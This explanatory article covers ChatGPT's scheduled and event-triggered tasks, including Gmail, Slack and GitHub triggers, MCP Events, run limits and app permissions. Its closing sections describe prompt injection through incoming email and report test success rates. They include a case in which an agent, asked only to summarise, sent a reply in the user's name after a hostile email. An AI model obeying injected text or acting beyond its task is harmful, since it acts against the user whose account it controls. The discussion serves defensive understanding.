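Advertising brings in much less than $54 per user. OpenAI shows ads on Free and Go, but not on Plus or higher plans. OpenAI reported earlier this year that its advertising pilot had passed $100 million in annualised revenue in under six weeks, and Sacra puts the annualised figure for August at $1 billion. The August figure works out to less than a dollar a year for each of the roughly 1.1 billion weekly users who don't pay.

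Three hourly checks could therefore cost over fifty times what an average free user brings in from ads. This estimate uses the prices OpenAI charges developers, so its own costs are probably lower, and a simple reminder needs far less computing than a price check. Even so, the gap is large enough to make free hourly tasks hard to justify.

Free users can chat without limit but can schedule only three daily tasks. The difference is that people pause to read the answers, do other things and sleep, while an hourly task runs 24 times a day even if nobody looks at the results.

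Flexible windows could reduce costs in another way. If a million free users wanted a briefing at exactly 7 am, OpenAI would need enough computing capacity to start a million runs almost at once, or many would arrive late. Spread evenly over four hours, the runs would start at about 70 a second. OpenAI hasn't said how long its windows are or whether it uses them to spread demand. The rule also gives people who need reminders at a precise time a reason to subscribe, so it would make commercial sense even without any saving.

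The limit on active tasks is harder to explain by computing cost. A yearly birthday reminder takes up one slot, and so does an hourly price watch, which runs 8,760 times as often. If OpenAI cared only about computing, it could limit total runs and leave the number of tasks unlimited. Slots make more sense as a way to sell subscriptions, because customers can compare them between plans and notice when they run out. The Plus subscriber who posted on the forum had noticed the limit but thought Pro was too expensive.

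OpenAI may also hope that free tasks will keep people coming back. A morning notification is a reason to open ChatGPT, and every visit is another chance to show an ad beside a conversation, though someone who reads only the notification probably won't see one. The Information reported on 28 July that ChatGPT was still nearing a billion weekly users, seven months after OpenAI's target date for reaching that number. It had 1.2 billion by late September, about five weeks after free tasks launched, but OpenAI had also just introduced unlimited text chats for free users. No public data separates the effects of the two changes.

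Subscribers still get most of ChatGPT's unattended features. On 2 December, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that dots, its always-on agents, were available on Plus worldwide and on Pro and Business, and were on by default for Enterprise. In one example, a dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. A free user can schedule a daily check of the television's price but has to ask the shop for the refund themselves.

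## How Gmail, Slack and GitHub events start a task

Suppose a parent is waiting for a swimming club to open registration for a summer course that usually fills within three hours. A task scheduled to run every hour could search the parent's Gmail for the announcement, but an event-triggered task, which requires Plus or a higher plan, can start when the email arrives. When OpenAI launched these tasks in August, it gave much the same example, in which ChatGPT summarises an email announcing that registration has opened.

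### Setting up a task

The parent first connects Gmail in ChatGPT's settings, under Apps. They then open Work on the web or in a mobile app and describe the event and the response, for example "When the swimming club emails me that registration is open, tell me the price and the deadline." Before relying on the task, the parent reviews its three parts, which might look like this:

| Part | What it sets | In this example |
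|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event that starts the task | A new message in the parent's personal Gmail account |
| Condition | The filter on that event | The sender is the swimming club |
| Prompt | What ChatGPT should do | If the email says that registration is open, give the price, the deadline and how to sign up. |

The parent also completes any authorisation that ChatGPT asks for at this point. The task then appears on the Scheduled page.

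When the club's email arrives, ChatGPT runs the prompt in Work and delivers the summary. If the parent had also asked ChatGPT to reply to the club, the task might pause for approval before sending anything. For an email that arrived at 2 am, ChatGPT might have a reply ready within minutes but not send it until the parent woke up and approved it.

The condition needs the most thought. A filter on the club's address also lets through its newsletters, and each one starts a needless run. A filter on the word "registration" in the subject line would exclude most newsletters but also an announcement titled "Sign-ups are now open!" For an email that matters, the broader address filter is safer, because a needless run does much less harm than missing a place on the course.

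The parent should also check which account the task watches. Since 28 August, people on most paid plans have been able to connect several Gmail accounts, and OpenAI extended this to other plugins on 17 September. If the task watches a work account and the club writes to a personal one, the parent hears nothing and has no reason to suspect a mistake.

OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* recommends running a task once in a regular chat and refining the result before scheduling it. The parent could try the prompt on last year's announcement, though this wouldn't test the trigger. To test both, the parent could temporarily change the sender in the condition to a friend's address and ask the friend to send a similar email.

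### New messages in Gmail

The arrival of a new message is the only Gmail event that can start a task, and users can filter messages by sender or subject. Because many other services send email, this trigger can also respond to events outside Gmail. For example, a bank's email about a large payment can start a task, even though ChatGPT's Finances feature can't.

Google gives software developers a standard way to detect new email, in which a program sends Gmail a request to "watch" a mailbox. When the mailbox changes, Gmail publishes a notification through Cloud Pub/Sub, Google's service for passing messages between programs. As Mixmax (2016), an email software company, explained, the notification contains an ID for a point in the mailbox's history but doesn't list the changes, so the program has to request everything that has changed since the last ID it received. It must then look up each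 new message before it can check the sender or subject.

Google's *Push Notifications* says that Gmail notifications usually arrive within a few seconds, but in extreme situations may arrive late or not at all. Gmail sends at most one notification per second for each user and drops any beyond that. Google therefore advises developers to check the mailbox themselves if they haven't received a notification for a while.

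A developer described one such failure on Google's forum in *Google Pub/Sub stops pushing events*. On 27 July 2026, the developer's company received no notifications for about 40 minutes from any mailbox it was watching, although new emails were arriving. The whole backlog then came through in about 40 seconds. It is unclear from one report how common these gaps are, but Google tells developers to expect this kind of delay.

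OpenAI calls its triggers webhooks but doesn't say in its release notes or help article whether it uses Pub/Sub for Gmail. A program can send webhooks even if it only checks Gmail periodically. *Gmail Pub/Sub Integration* explains that EmailEngine, a program that connects other software to mailboxes, can receive Gmail's notifications through Pub/Sub and then send webhooks. Without Pub/Sub, it checks each Gmail account about every ten minutes, so an event would reach it about five minutes late on average, however quickly EmailEngine passed it on. Users who need to know how fast ChatGPT responds to an email will have to time it.

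### Messages in Slack channels

A new message in a Slack channel can start a task. In OpenAI's example, a client shares feedback in a channel and ChatGPT then drafts the next steps. The user has to add @ChatGPT to every channel that a task should monitor.

Slack's own rules probably explain that requirement. According to Slack's developer guide, *The Events API*, a bot (an automated account) receives messages from the channels it belongs to. OpenAI therefore likely uses Slack's standard interface, although it doesn't say so. Under Slack's rule, a task for a channel without @ChatGPT would never start, even if the user has connected Slack and can read every message there.

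Slack's interface is simpler than Gmail's. When someone posts a message, Slack sends the receiving server one request describing the event. The server confirms receipt, then processes the event. A program can therefore search the message for a word or name without first making another request to find out what has changed.

If a delivery fails, Slack sends the event again. Retries make lost events less likely but can create duplicates. For example, if the server receives an event but its confirmation is lost, Slack may resend the event because it can't tell that the delivery succeeded. Each event has a unique ID, so the server can detect and ignore duplicates.

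Gmail has produced duplicates for a different reason. Mixmax found that if it sent several watch requests for one user at once, Gmail created several subscriptions and reported every event several times. Mixmax's system was soon receiving more than 1,000 requests a second and had to be switched off. That was ten years ago, and Google may have fixed the problem since.

OpenAI doesn't describe how ChatGPT handles duplicate events. A repeated summary would be a minor nuisance, but replying to a client twice would be embarrassing, which is a good reason to keep approval on for messages ChatGPT sends to other people.

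A task can also create its own events. Google warns developers about notification loops, in which a program's response to one notification causes another. In Slack, someone might ask ChatGPT to summarise each new message in a support channel and post the summary in the same channel. The summary is a new message too, so it could start the task again. OpenAI may well ignore ChatGPT's own posts, but it doesn't mention this in its help article. Sending the summaries to a different channel avoids the risk.

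OpenAI lists only channel messages as Slack events, so a direct message probably can't start a task. Its help article names two filters for Gmail but none for Slack. A user who wants to hear only about refund requests can say so when describing the task, then check whether ChatGPT puts that instruction in the condition or the prompt. If it is only in the prompt, every message in the channel will start a run.

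### Pull requests on GitHub

Programmers who share a project usually make their changes in a separate copy, called a branch, and then open a pull request, which is a request to merge those changes into the project's main version. Colleagues read the changes, comment on them and may ask for corrections. The author can add more commits, or saved sets of changes, until someone merges or closes the pull request.

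A single pull request can therefore cause many events. GitHub's *About automations*, which covers GitHub's own AI automations, distinguishes between "opened", when someone creates a pull request, and "synchronized", when someone adds new commits to it. A pull request that the author revises three times causes one "opened" event and three "synchronized" events. A task that checks code for mistakes should respond to all four, because each revision may introduce a new mistake, but a task that welcomes new contributors should respond only to "opened" so that it doesn't welcome the same person four times.

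OpenAI says that tasks can respond to "supported pull request activity" in GitHub, but its help article doesn't list the events, so users can't tell from it whether a comment, an approval or a merge can start a task. They have to check whether the trigger ChatGPT proposes matches their request.

The repository, where the project's code is stored, must be on github.com, and the user must have authorised ChatGPT to access it. The github.com requirement appears to rule out the version of GitHub that some companies run on their own servers.

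GitHub's automations can also start when someone opens an issue, such as a bug report, and they can filter pull requests by the files that changed. OpenAI mentions neither option. A team that wants ChatGPT to sort new bug reports could use a clock task instead, or have GitHub send its usual notification emails to a Gmail account and use those as the trigger. (OpenAI has also opened triggers to further apps since September.)

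### Checking every hour or waiting for an event

As with the price watch, an email waits 30 minutes on average for an hourly check and 12 hours for a daily one. Clock tasks also run whether or not anything has arrived, whereas the number of event-triggered runs depends on how many matching events occur:

| | Daily check | Hourly check | Event-triggered task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on a day with no matching emails | 1 | 24 | 0 |
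| Runs on a day with 3 | 1 | 24 | Up to 3 |
| Runs on a day with 100 | 1 | 24 | Up to 100 |
| Average wait before a run | 12 hours | 30 minutes | Probably seconds or minutes |

For the swimming course, the choice between a daily check and an hourly one matters most. If the course fills in three hours, a daily check has only a 3 in 24 chance, or 12.5%, of running in time. An hourly check always runs in time and leaves the parent at least two hours to sign up. The event-triggered task starts about half an hour sooner than the hourly check on average. Its main advantage here is avoiding hundreds of unnecessary checks over the weeks of waiting, though the extra half hour would matter if the places went in twenty minutes.

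The advantage disappears when events are frequent. Above 24 matching events a day, an event-triggered task can run more often than an hourly one, because each hourly run can handle everything that arrived since the last check. A task that runs on a schedule is also better for following a discussion. A Slack message such as "Yes, let's do that" means little without the messages before it, and one summary at 5 pm is more useful than 100 alerts to someone who wants to know what a team decided.

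The two methods also fail differently. If an hourly check fails, the next one can still find the email, which normally stays in the mailbox. If an event notification gets lost, the event-triggered task may never run. Google advises developers to combine notifications with occasional checks, and this works for users too. The parent could add a daily scheduled task that looks for the same announcement. It would take up another task slot and wouldn't guarantee a place on this course, but for less urgent matters it would limit the delay from a lost notification to a day.

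### Forty-five messages in an hour

A task triggered only by emails from one sender will rarely come close to the shared limit of 30 runs an hour and 720 a day, but a task that follows a busy Slack channel without a filter can use up the 30 runs before the hour is over.

Suppose a support channel receives 45 messages in an hour, one every 80 seconds. If each message starts its own run, ChatGPT reaches the limit with the thirtieth message, after 40 minutes, and has no runs left for the last 15.

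OpenAI says that it may group multiple events together, but not how many or over what period. Grouping could solve the problem easily:

| How ChatGPT handles the 45 messages | Runs used | Messages without a run that hour |
|---|---|---|
| One run per message | 30 | 15 |
| One run for every three messages | 15 | 0 |
| One run every five minutes | 12 | 0 |

Groups need to average only 1.5 messages for 45 messages to fit within the limit. Grouping adds a short delay, about two and a half minutes on average if ChatGPT starts a run every five minutes. Because a run may cover one message or several, a prompt such as "For each new message, give a one-line summary and say who should answer it" is more suitable than "Summarise the message and say who should answer it", which is worded for a single message.

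OpenAI's help article doesn't say whether ChatGPT discards messages beyond the limit or saves them for later. At 45 messages an hour, the channel receives 360 messages in an eight-hour day, but ChatGPT can make only 240 runs. Without grouping, it would either ignore 120 messages or end the day with them still waiting. Clearing that backlog at 30 an hour would take another three or four hours, depending on how OpenAI counts an hour. An hourly clock task would have dealt with every message within an hour of its arrival.

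Because the tasks share one limit, a busy task can also block an important one. If the parent in the swimming example also followed this support channel, the channel could use up the available runs in 40 minutes. An email from the club five minutes later might then get no response until the next hour, or none at all. OpenAI doesn't mention any way to give one task priority over another.

A condition should help, but the help article also doesn't specify whether filtered-out events count towards the limit. Suppose only six of the 45 messages meet the condition. If ChatGPT counts only those, it uses six runs. If it counts every message, it still reaches the limit after 40 minutes, and about two of the six relevant messages arrive after that.

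OpenAI's wording favours the first possibility, because it limits how often tasks can "run", and a message that fails the condition shouldn't start a run. This interpretation is most convincing for Gmail, where ordinary software can compare a sender or subject with the filter. It is less certain for a condition such as "the customer sounds angry", because an AI model has to read each message to decide, and OpenAI might count that as a run.

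A gap in notifications could cause the same problem in a quieter mailbox. An inbox that receives 45 emails an hour would get 30 during a 40-minute gap. If those 30 notifications then arrived at once, as the developer's did in July, an unfiltered task could use up a full hour's runs in under a minute.

### When a task stops responding

When an event-triggered task sends nothing, it is even harder to know why than when a monitoring task sends nothing. The user can check whether an hourly task ran recently, but an event-triggered task may go weeks without running and still be working correctly.

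The fault is often in the connection to the app. ChatGPT can lose access to a service when the user disconnects the account, an employer withdraws permission or the service cancels the authorisation. Slack can notify an app's developer when someone removes the app or cancels its access, so OpenAI could warn the user, but it doesn't say that it does. Reconnecting the account should restore access.

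Gmail notifications depend on a watch, which the developer has to renew before it expires, according to Google's *Method*, a reference page on the watch request. Nylas' *Gmail push notifications*, a guide from a company that sells email tools to developers, says a watch lasts at most seven days and that the most common failure is an expired watch, which stops notifications without an error. If OpenAI uses this system, it has to renew the watch, and a user whose watch had expired would still see a connected account and an active task.

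If a task stops responding, OpenAI tells users to check the Scheduled page for a pause or a pending approval, then confirm that the app is still connected and authorised. This advice suggests that one unanswered approval request can stop a task from responding to later events. Someone who ignores a request to approve a reply on Friday may find on Monday that the task has handled nothing since.

Like monitoring tasks, event-triggered tasks may pause for inactivity. The swimming task might wait two months for a single email, which could look like inactivity even though the parent wants it to keep waiting.

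OpenAI doesn't say whether a resumed task processes the events it missed while paused. It is safest to assume it doesn't and to ask ChatGPT to search the mailbox or channel for that period. Afterwards, a test message that meets the condition will show whether the trigger works again.

Users can't edit trigger conditions in the desktop app. If a filter turns out to be too narrow, they have to open ChatGPT in a browser or on a phone to change it.

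## How other apps can supply triggers

OpenAI built the first triggers for Gmail, Slack and GitHub. On 29 September 2026, it announced support for MCP Events, which lets other companies supply triggers from their own services. For example, a web hosting company can offer an event for a failed update, and its customers can have ChatGPT respond to it.

Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic, which makes Claude, introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*. A company that adopts MCP runs an MCP server, a program that lists what the company's service can do and handles requests from AI applications. The same server can work with ChatGPT, Claude and other applications that support MCP, so the company doesn't need to build a separate connection for each. *Two Years of MCP Builders*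 (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 2,500 contributors to the project.

*The dream of real-time MCP (and what stands in the way)* (Shapiro, 2026) explains that, with MCP originally, an AI agent learned that a price had changed or a build had failed only when it next made a request, or not at all. MCP Events lets an application subscribe to such changes.

### Subscribing to a failed build

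Firerun's *Netlify Events Can Now Trigger ChatGPT Automations* (2026) reports that on 7 October Netlify, a company that hosts websites, announced three events that can trigger ChatGPT automations: a successful deployment, a failed build and a new form submission.

A build turns a website's source files into finished pages, and a deployment puts those pages online. If a build fails, the old version of the site normally stays up, so the problem is easy to miss. For example, if a volunteer adds a fundraising concert to a charity's website but a typo in the code makes the build fail, visitors still see a working site that doesn't mention the concert.

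To catch a failed build, the volunteer connects Netlify in ChatGPT and writes, "When a build of our website fails, explain why and suggest a fix." ChatGPT and Netlify's server handle the rest. *MCP Events* (Alexander, 2026), a February draft, describes how such a subscription could work, and ChatGPT's version follows the same outline.

ChatGPT first asks the server for its list of events. In Alexander's draft, each entry has a name, a description, the filters it accepts and the details that its messages will contain. ChatGPT then picks the event that fits the request and subscribes to it. For the charity, the subscription might look like this:

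| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event name | Selects the event | Build failed |
| Filters | Narrow down the event | Only the charity's website |
| Callback address | Shows Netlify where to send messages | A web address that OpenAI controls |
| Signing secret | Lets ChatGPT check who sent a message | A long random string |

The server verifies the callback address before using it. Otherwise, an attacker could subscribe with someone else's address and have the service flood it with messages. If the address passes, the server stores the subscription and replies with a time by which ChatGPT must renew it.

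When the build fails, the server sends the callback address a message with an event ID, the time and some details of the failure. It adds a signature, a code calculated from the message and the secret. ChatGPT does the same calculation and compares the results. A match shows that the sender knew the secret and that nobody altered the message on the way. ChatGPT can then start the task.

The message may not include the full build log, which usually shows the cause of the failure. ChatGPT might have to request the log separately through Netlify's plugin or MCP server. Without the log, it can report the failure but may have to guess the cause.

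ChatGPT supplies the signing secret, whereas in Alexander's draft the service normally creates one and sends it back. Under the draft, a service that restarts and loses its subscriptions issues a new secret at the next renewal. An application that keeps using the old secret would then reject every genuine message as a forgery. ChatGPT should avoid this problem because it can send the same secret again.

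A message with a valid signature can still have unsafe content. A form submission, for example, contains whatever a website visitor typed, which could include a prompt injection. Alexander's draft therefore treats the contents of every event as untrusted. Firerun considers the failed build the obvious event to try first. It considers form submissions riskier because they contain visitors' personal data.

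In August, the volunteer could have used Netlify's emails about failed builds as a Gmail trigger instead. A direct event is more precise because the filter applies to the website itself, not the wording of a subject line. It also removes Gmail as a possible point of failure.

### Polling, streaming and webhooks

MCP Events can deliver events through polling, streaming or webhooks. ChatGPT supported only webhooks at the end of October, according to Shapiro. OpenAI's developer guide, *MCP Events*, likewise covers setting up subscriptions and webhook delivery.

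Unlike an hourly ChatGPT task, polling under MCP Events uses ordinary software to check for events and runs the AI model only when there is one. In one example in Alexander's draft, the server requests the next check after 30 seconds. That makes 2,880 checks a day, none of which uses the model if nothing happens. The simple page-watching program in SentinelBench saved money in the same way.

Polling also makes it easy for an application that has been offline for an hour to catch up. With each answer, the server returns a cursor, which works like a bookmark. The application sends the cursor back at the next check to get everything since then.

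In streaming, the server sends events as they happen over a connection that stays open. The draft requires the server to send regular signals even when there are no events to send, and recommends at least one every 30 seconds. If the application receives nothing for about a minute, it should treat the connection as failed and reconnect.

Streaming is most useful when seconds matter. Shapiro, who works at Sanity, which makes software for managing website content, describes an AI agent that updates product descriptions in an online shop. When a person opens one of the products and starts typing, the agent detects this and waits for them to finish instead of overwriting their work. Sanity had to add streaming to Pi, an open-source program for running agents, because no existing MCP application supported it.

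Webhooks suit ChatGPT's tasks better than streaming does. The charity's task may wait months for a failed build, and with a webhook neither side has to keep a connection open in the meantime. But a webhook message can get lost, as Gmail's notifications can.

Alexander's draft partly solves this. Each webhook message carries a cursor, which the application sends back when it renews the subscription. If the subscription has lapsed or the server has restarted, the server can resend what the application missed, provided it kept a record. Event IDs deal with duplicates, as they do in Slack.

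A service can choose which delivery methods to offer for each event. ChatGPT can't subscribe to an event offered only through polling, such as the new-email event in Alexander's examples, though a real email service could offer webhooks too. A company that already has an MCP server may therefore need to do extra work before its events can start a ChatGPT task.

Shapiro also tested webhooks with ChatGPT. He asked it to act as a personal shopper and watch the products in a demonstration shop. When the price of a blouse rose from $148 to $248, ChatGPT reported that the outfit was over budget, and it reported again when the price came back down. Because the shop sends a message whenever a price changes, this method could catch the 40-minute sale that an hourly price watch might miss. But Sanity controlled the shop's data and could connect it to ChatGPT, which a customer of an ordinary shop can't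 do.

According to Shapiro, ChatGPT could receive these events in Work chats on the web, in the desktop app with its Cloud option selected, and in dots. That doesn't quite match the desktop restriction on OpenAI's help page. The difference may be that Shapiro is describing where events arrive, while the help page covers where users set up tasks. Anyone who can't find the option on the desktop can try the web version, which both sources include.

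### From a draft to an accepted extension

OpenAI adopted MCP Events before it was an official part of the standard. Alexander's draft dates from 19 February 2026, and OpenAI announced its support on 29 September. The formal proposal, SEP-3415, followed on 5 October, two days before Netlify's announcement. (The MCP project uses Specification Enhancement Proposals, or SEPs, to decide on major changes.) The proposal was still a draft when Shapiro wrote about it on 30 October.

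By early December, the Model Context Protocol project's index listed MCP Events as Final, so descriptions of it as a draft or proposed addition are out of date.

Under the Model Context Protocol's *SEP guidelines*, a proposal needs a working prototype and votes from more than half of the core maintainers, who decide what goes into the standard. It becomes Final after its author has added the specification text and completed a reference implementation, a working example for other developers to follow.

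Although the proposal is marked "Final", MCP Events itself has most likely only just reached Beta, the stage before Stable. Events is an extension, an optional addition to the core standard. An extension moves to Beta when its first proposal is accepted, and to Stable when a second one is. Companies that support Events now may therefore have to update their servers later.

The Model Context Protocol working group responsible for Events also has more to do. Its charter sets a goal of reference implementations in at least two of the project's best-supported software kits, along with tests that check whether a program follows the rules. Such tests matter when different companies build the two ends of a connection. For example, under the February draft, a service should accept a signing secret chosen by the application but doesn't have to, so a server that rejected ChatGPT's secret could have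 followed the draft and still not worked with ChatGPT.

### When a subscription outlasts the user's access

WorkOS, which sells login and access software to developers, has warned that a subscription of this kind can continue after the access token used to create it has stopped working. The service gives ChatGPT this token, a temporary digital pass, when a user connects an account, and ChatGPT presents it with each request. If the token has expired or the service has cancelled it, the request fails. But webhook messages go from the service to ChatGPT, so they don't use the token.

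Suppose the volunteer also subscribed to submissions from the charity's contact form, then left the charity, and an administrator removed them from the Netlify project. If Netlify's server checked their rights only when they subscribed, it could keep sending strangers' names and messages to the former volunteer's ChatGPT account. Valid signatures would not prevent this, because they verify only who sent the data, not whether the recipient should still receive it.

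The service needs to check whether the user still has access, regardless of whether the original token is still valid. Ending every subscription when its token expires would be simple but too strict, because access tokens often last only about an hour and applications routinely get new ones without involving the user. The charity's failed-build task would stop within hours even though the volunteer was still entitled to the information.

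Alexander's draft limits the problem by making every webhook subscription expire unless the application renews it. The main purpose is to clear out abandoned subscriptions, but each renewal also lets the service recheck the user's permissions. If the user lacks permission for an event, the service can refuse the renewal and return an error that the draft includes for this case.

How much information gets out depends on when the service checks. If the volunteer's subscription runs until 11:00, the possibilities are:

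| When the service checks the user's rights | How long messages continue after 10:05 |
|---|---|
| Only when the user first subscribes | For as long as ChatGPT keeps renewing |
| At each renewal | Up to 55 minutes |
| Before each message | They stop at once if the service's records are up to date |

If the form receives 12 submissions an hour, checking only at renewal would expose about 11 of them. A week-long subscription could expose up to 2,016. The draft lets the service choose how long a subscription lasts, so an expiry time alone doesn't guarantee much.

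Checking before every message is the safest option, but it adds work for a busy service. It is probably worthwhile for form submissions and unnecessary for an event that reveals only that a build has failed. A service can also put less in each message. If Netlify sent only the ID of a new submission, ChatGPT would have to request the text with a valid token, and that request would fail once the volunteer had lost access. Gmail's notifications work in much the same way.

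OpenAI can't solve the problem by itself, because it doesn't know that the charity has removed the volunteer until the service refuses a request or a renewal. It can stop renewing the subscription when a user disconnects the app or deletes the task, and the draft also lets an application cancel a subscription immediately. An organisation that removes someone from a project shouldn't rely on that person to disconnect the app or delete the task, and should ask the service whether removal also ends their event subscriptions.

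## What a task may do and how hostile messages can misuse it

A freelance designer could have each client email start a task that either summarises the email for the designer or answers it on the designer's behalf. Either task needs access to the same Gmail account, but the designer can check a poor summary against the email, while a poor answer will already have reached the client.

### Reading, drafting and replying

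ChatGPT only has to read to write the summary. It opens the email, perhaps looks up earlier messages from the client, and posts the summary in the task's conversation. To answer the client, it also has to send a message from the designer's account. A task can instead draft a reply for the designer to send.

Whether a draft counts as a change depends on where ChatGPT puts it. OpenAI's developer guide, *Plugins*, tells developers to label any tool that creates, modifies or deletes something outside the conversation as a write action. A draft written in the task's conversation changes nothing in Gmail, so ChatGPT needs only read access to produce it. Saving the same text to Gmail's drafts folder is a write action, even though nobody else can see it there.

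The guide also counts sending data elsewhere as a write action, so that ChatGPT can ask the user to confirm it. OpenAI often rejects plugins for wrong or missing labels. It doesn't verify custom apps, which organisations add for themselves, so a mislabelled tool in one could be harder to catch.

Drafting is a good compromise for client emails. Since 8 June 2026, Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users have been able to send a draft through Gmail or Outlook from a ChatGPT conversation on the web. If this also works in a task's conversation, the designer can read and send the draft with about as much effort as approving an automatic reply, and the task doesn't have to pause.

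Users can also write a limit into the prompt. In OpenAI's example, a task prepares briefs for the day's meetings from Gmail and Google Calendar "without sending messages or changing events". That wording prevents misunderstandings, but the model has to follow it. App permissions are a firmer limit because they don't depend only on the prompt.

### When ChatGPT asks first

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI let users choose when ChatGPT asks before using a connected app: every time, before making changes, or only before important changes. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* now describes four settings. For the designer's tasks, they would work roughly like this:

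| Setting | Reading the client's email | Sending a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks first | Asks first |
| Allow read actions | Goes ahead | Asks first |
| Allow low-risk actions | Goes ahead | Probably asks first, or refuses |
| Allow all actions | Goes ahead | Goes ahead if ChatGPT supports the action |

OpenAI says that actions such as sending an email, editing a file, changing account settings, making a purchase or sharing sensitive information may need extra review. It doesn't list low-risk actions.

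In a September release note about health data, OpenAI said "Allow low-risk actions" is the default for people who haven't changed their plugin settings. It added that more than 70% of people using its Health feature already let ChatGPT use their connected data without asking each time. That figure covers data use, so it doesn't show that people want ChatGPT to send emails unprompted.

None of the four settings makes an app strictly read-only. Under "Allow read actions", ChatGPT can still propose a reply and wait for permission to send it. "Always ask" is safer but makes little sense for a summary task, because the designer would have to approve each email before ChatGPT read it, which would save little effort. "Allow all actions" is missing from the standard account-wide menu, though it may be available for an individual app or account, and OpenAI warns that it carries elevated risk. Each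 connected account can have its own setting, so the designer could be stricter with a personal mailbox than with a work one.

When a task pauses for approval, ChatGPT shows a card describing the app and the proposed action. The user can refuse the action, approve it once, or approve it and allow future low-risk actions from that account. On some personal accounts, the card offers "Always allow", which removes the approval request from later runs. OpenAI doesn't offer that option to members of managed workspaces or for actions that need additional safety review.

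ChatGPT may deny a sensitive action outright, without showing an approval card. A task that answers email could therefore fail on an unusual message without giving the designer a chance to approve the reply.

*Agentao* (2026) describes a different way to handle the user's absence, in a system that runs AI agents inside other programs. For an unattended daily digest, the operator decides beforehand what the agent may do. If an action is refused, the run fails with a visible error, and the scheduler can try again or alert someone. ChatGPT's pause lets the user finish the job, but it works badly for anyone who misses the notification.

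### Websites that need a sign-in

OpenAI released signed-in browsing in ChatGPT Work on 25 August, the same day as triggers. Work's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, can open pages, click buttons and fill in forms. Signed-in browsing also lets it use websites that require an account, such as a utility company's customer pages. OpenAI first offered signed-in browsing to Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* now lists the cloud browser for every paid plan except Go.

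When ChatGPT reaches a login page, it pauses and shows the user a secure form. The username and password go straight to the remote browser, and the model doesn't see them. The user stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires or they clear the site's data. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* found that this login process worked best on a mobile device and with simple login systems.

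By default, ChatGPT asks before it opens a new website. Users can instead have it check the address and ask only if the site seems unsafe. They can also let it open any site without asking, but OpenAI advises against this. ChatGPT should still ask before it confirms a booking or makes a payment, even on a site the user has allowed.

OpenAI hasn't said outright whether scheduled runs can use these signed-in sessions. In its July launch post, it wrote that scheduled tasks can use "your connected apps and browser", and gave the example of checking websites and dashboards each morning. So at least some scheduled runs can browse. But the post came out seven weeks before signed-in browsing, and "browser" may refer to the one in the desktop app.

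The cloud browser's help page doesn't mention schedules either, though it says that sign-ins last for "future tasks" and that work continues after the user leaves. Most likely, a scheduled run in Work can use a session that is still open and pauses if the website requires a new sign-in. A user could test this by signing in to their electricity supplier's website in Work, then scheduling a single run that reports the latest bill.

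Even if this works, many websites end a session after a few days, and banks often do so within minutes, so a monthly task would often stop at the login page. Connected apps are a better choice where they exist, and OpenAI recommends them over the browser.

### How an outsider can start a run

Prompt injection is text in an email, web page or file that an AI model wrongly treats as an instruction. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes it as a third party's attempt to make an AI system follow malicious instructions or reveal sensitive information. It is possible because the model receives both the user's request and the outside content as text, and can't always tell which to obey.

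Event triggers make this more serious. When a task starts on new mail, the sender decides when ChatGPT runs and supplies text that it reads. The sender can pick a time when the designer is probably asleep, and can try again by sending another email. A task that runs on a schedule may also read a hostile email, but only at its next run. When the designer asks ChatGPT about an email in a chat, they choose the moment and can watch what happens.

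An outsider who writes to the summary task normally gets nothing back, but the answering task may send a reply, which shows the outsider how ChatGPT responded and could help them improve the next attempt.

But an agent asked only for a summary may do more than summarise. In an example from *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), the user asked an agent to summarise an email about staff training. The first two versions of the attack failed. After the third, the agent wrote the summary and also used its email tool to send a reply in the user's name, confirming attendance and asking the recipient to mark a training record as complete.

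### What tests of prompt injection have found

OpenAI's own tests show its models rapidly getting better at resisting hostile instructions. The company tested GPT-5.6 with ones generated by an automated attacker called GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks made directly in the chat and 3.77% of indirect attacks, which arrive through material such as emails and web pages. One technique that worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, worked less than 10% of the time against Sol.

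OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, compared with 96.23% for Sol. Astra's failure rate was therefore about one-eighteenth of Sol's (0.21% versus 3.77%). OpenAI also stopped using an older test called "Connectors", its former name for connected apps, because recent models had almost no room left to improve on it. As a result, the card has no separate score for connected apps.

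Repeated attempts are harder to resist. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, tried 1,810 selected attacks on both models in coding, computer use and other work with tools. It estimated a 27.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Sol, and an 8.5% chance against Astra. ChatGPT allows 30 event-triggered runs an hour, twice that number of attempts. The attacks came from earlier competitions and were probably stronger than most people will ever receive, so these figures don't estimate the risk to an ordinary mailbox.

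A low success rate can still produce many successful attacks. In a large competition reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), attacks hidden in ordinary-looking content succeeded in 3.4% of 103,305 attempts, or about 3,500 times.

Of the tests done outside OpenAI, *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) is the closest to the designer's situation. It gave OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can install on their own computers, real test accounts on Gmail, Slack, WhatsApp and Telegram, along with files and a small cryptocurrency wallet. The 169 attacks tried to make the agent reveal protected information or summaries of the inbox, weaken security settings, run unsafe code or transfer money. An attack counted only if the hostile text influenced the agent and the agent did what the attacker wanted.

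For the 50 email attacks, Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Email (n=50)* lists success rates from 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 20% for GPT-5.3-Codex. These results stand beside OpenAI's like this:

| Test | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, indirect attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
| OpenAI, indirect attacks | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
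| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
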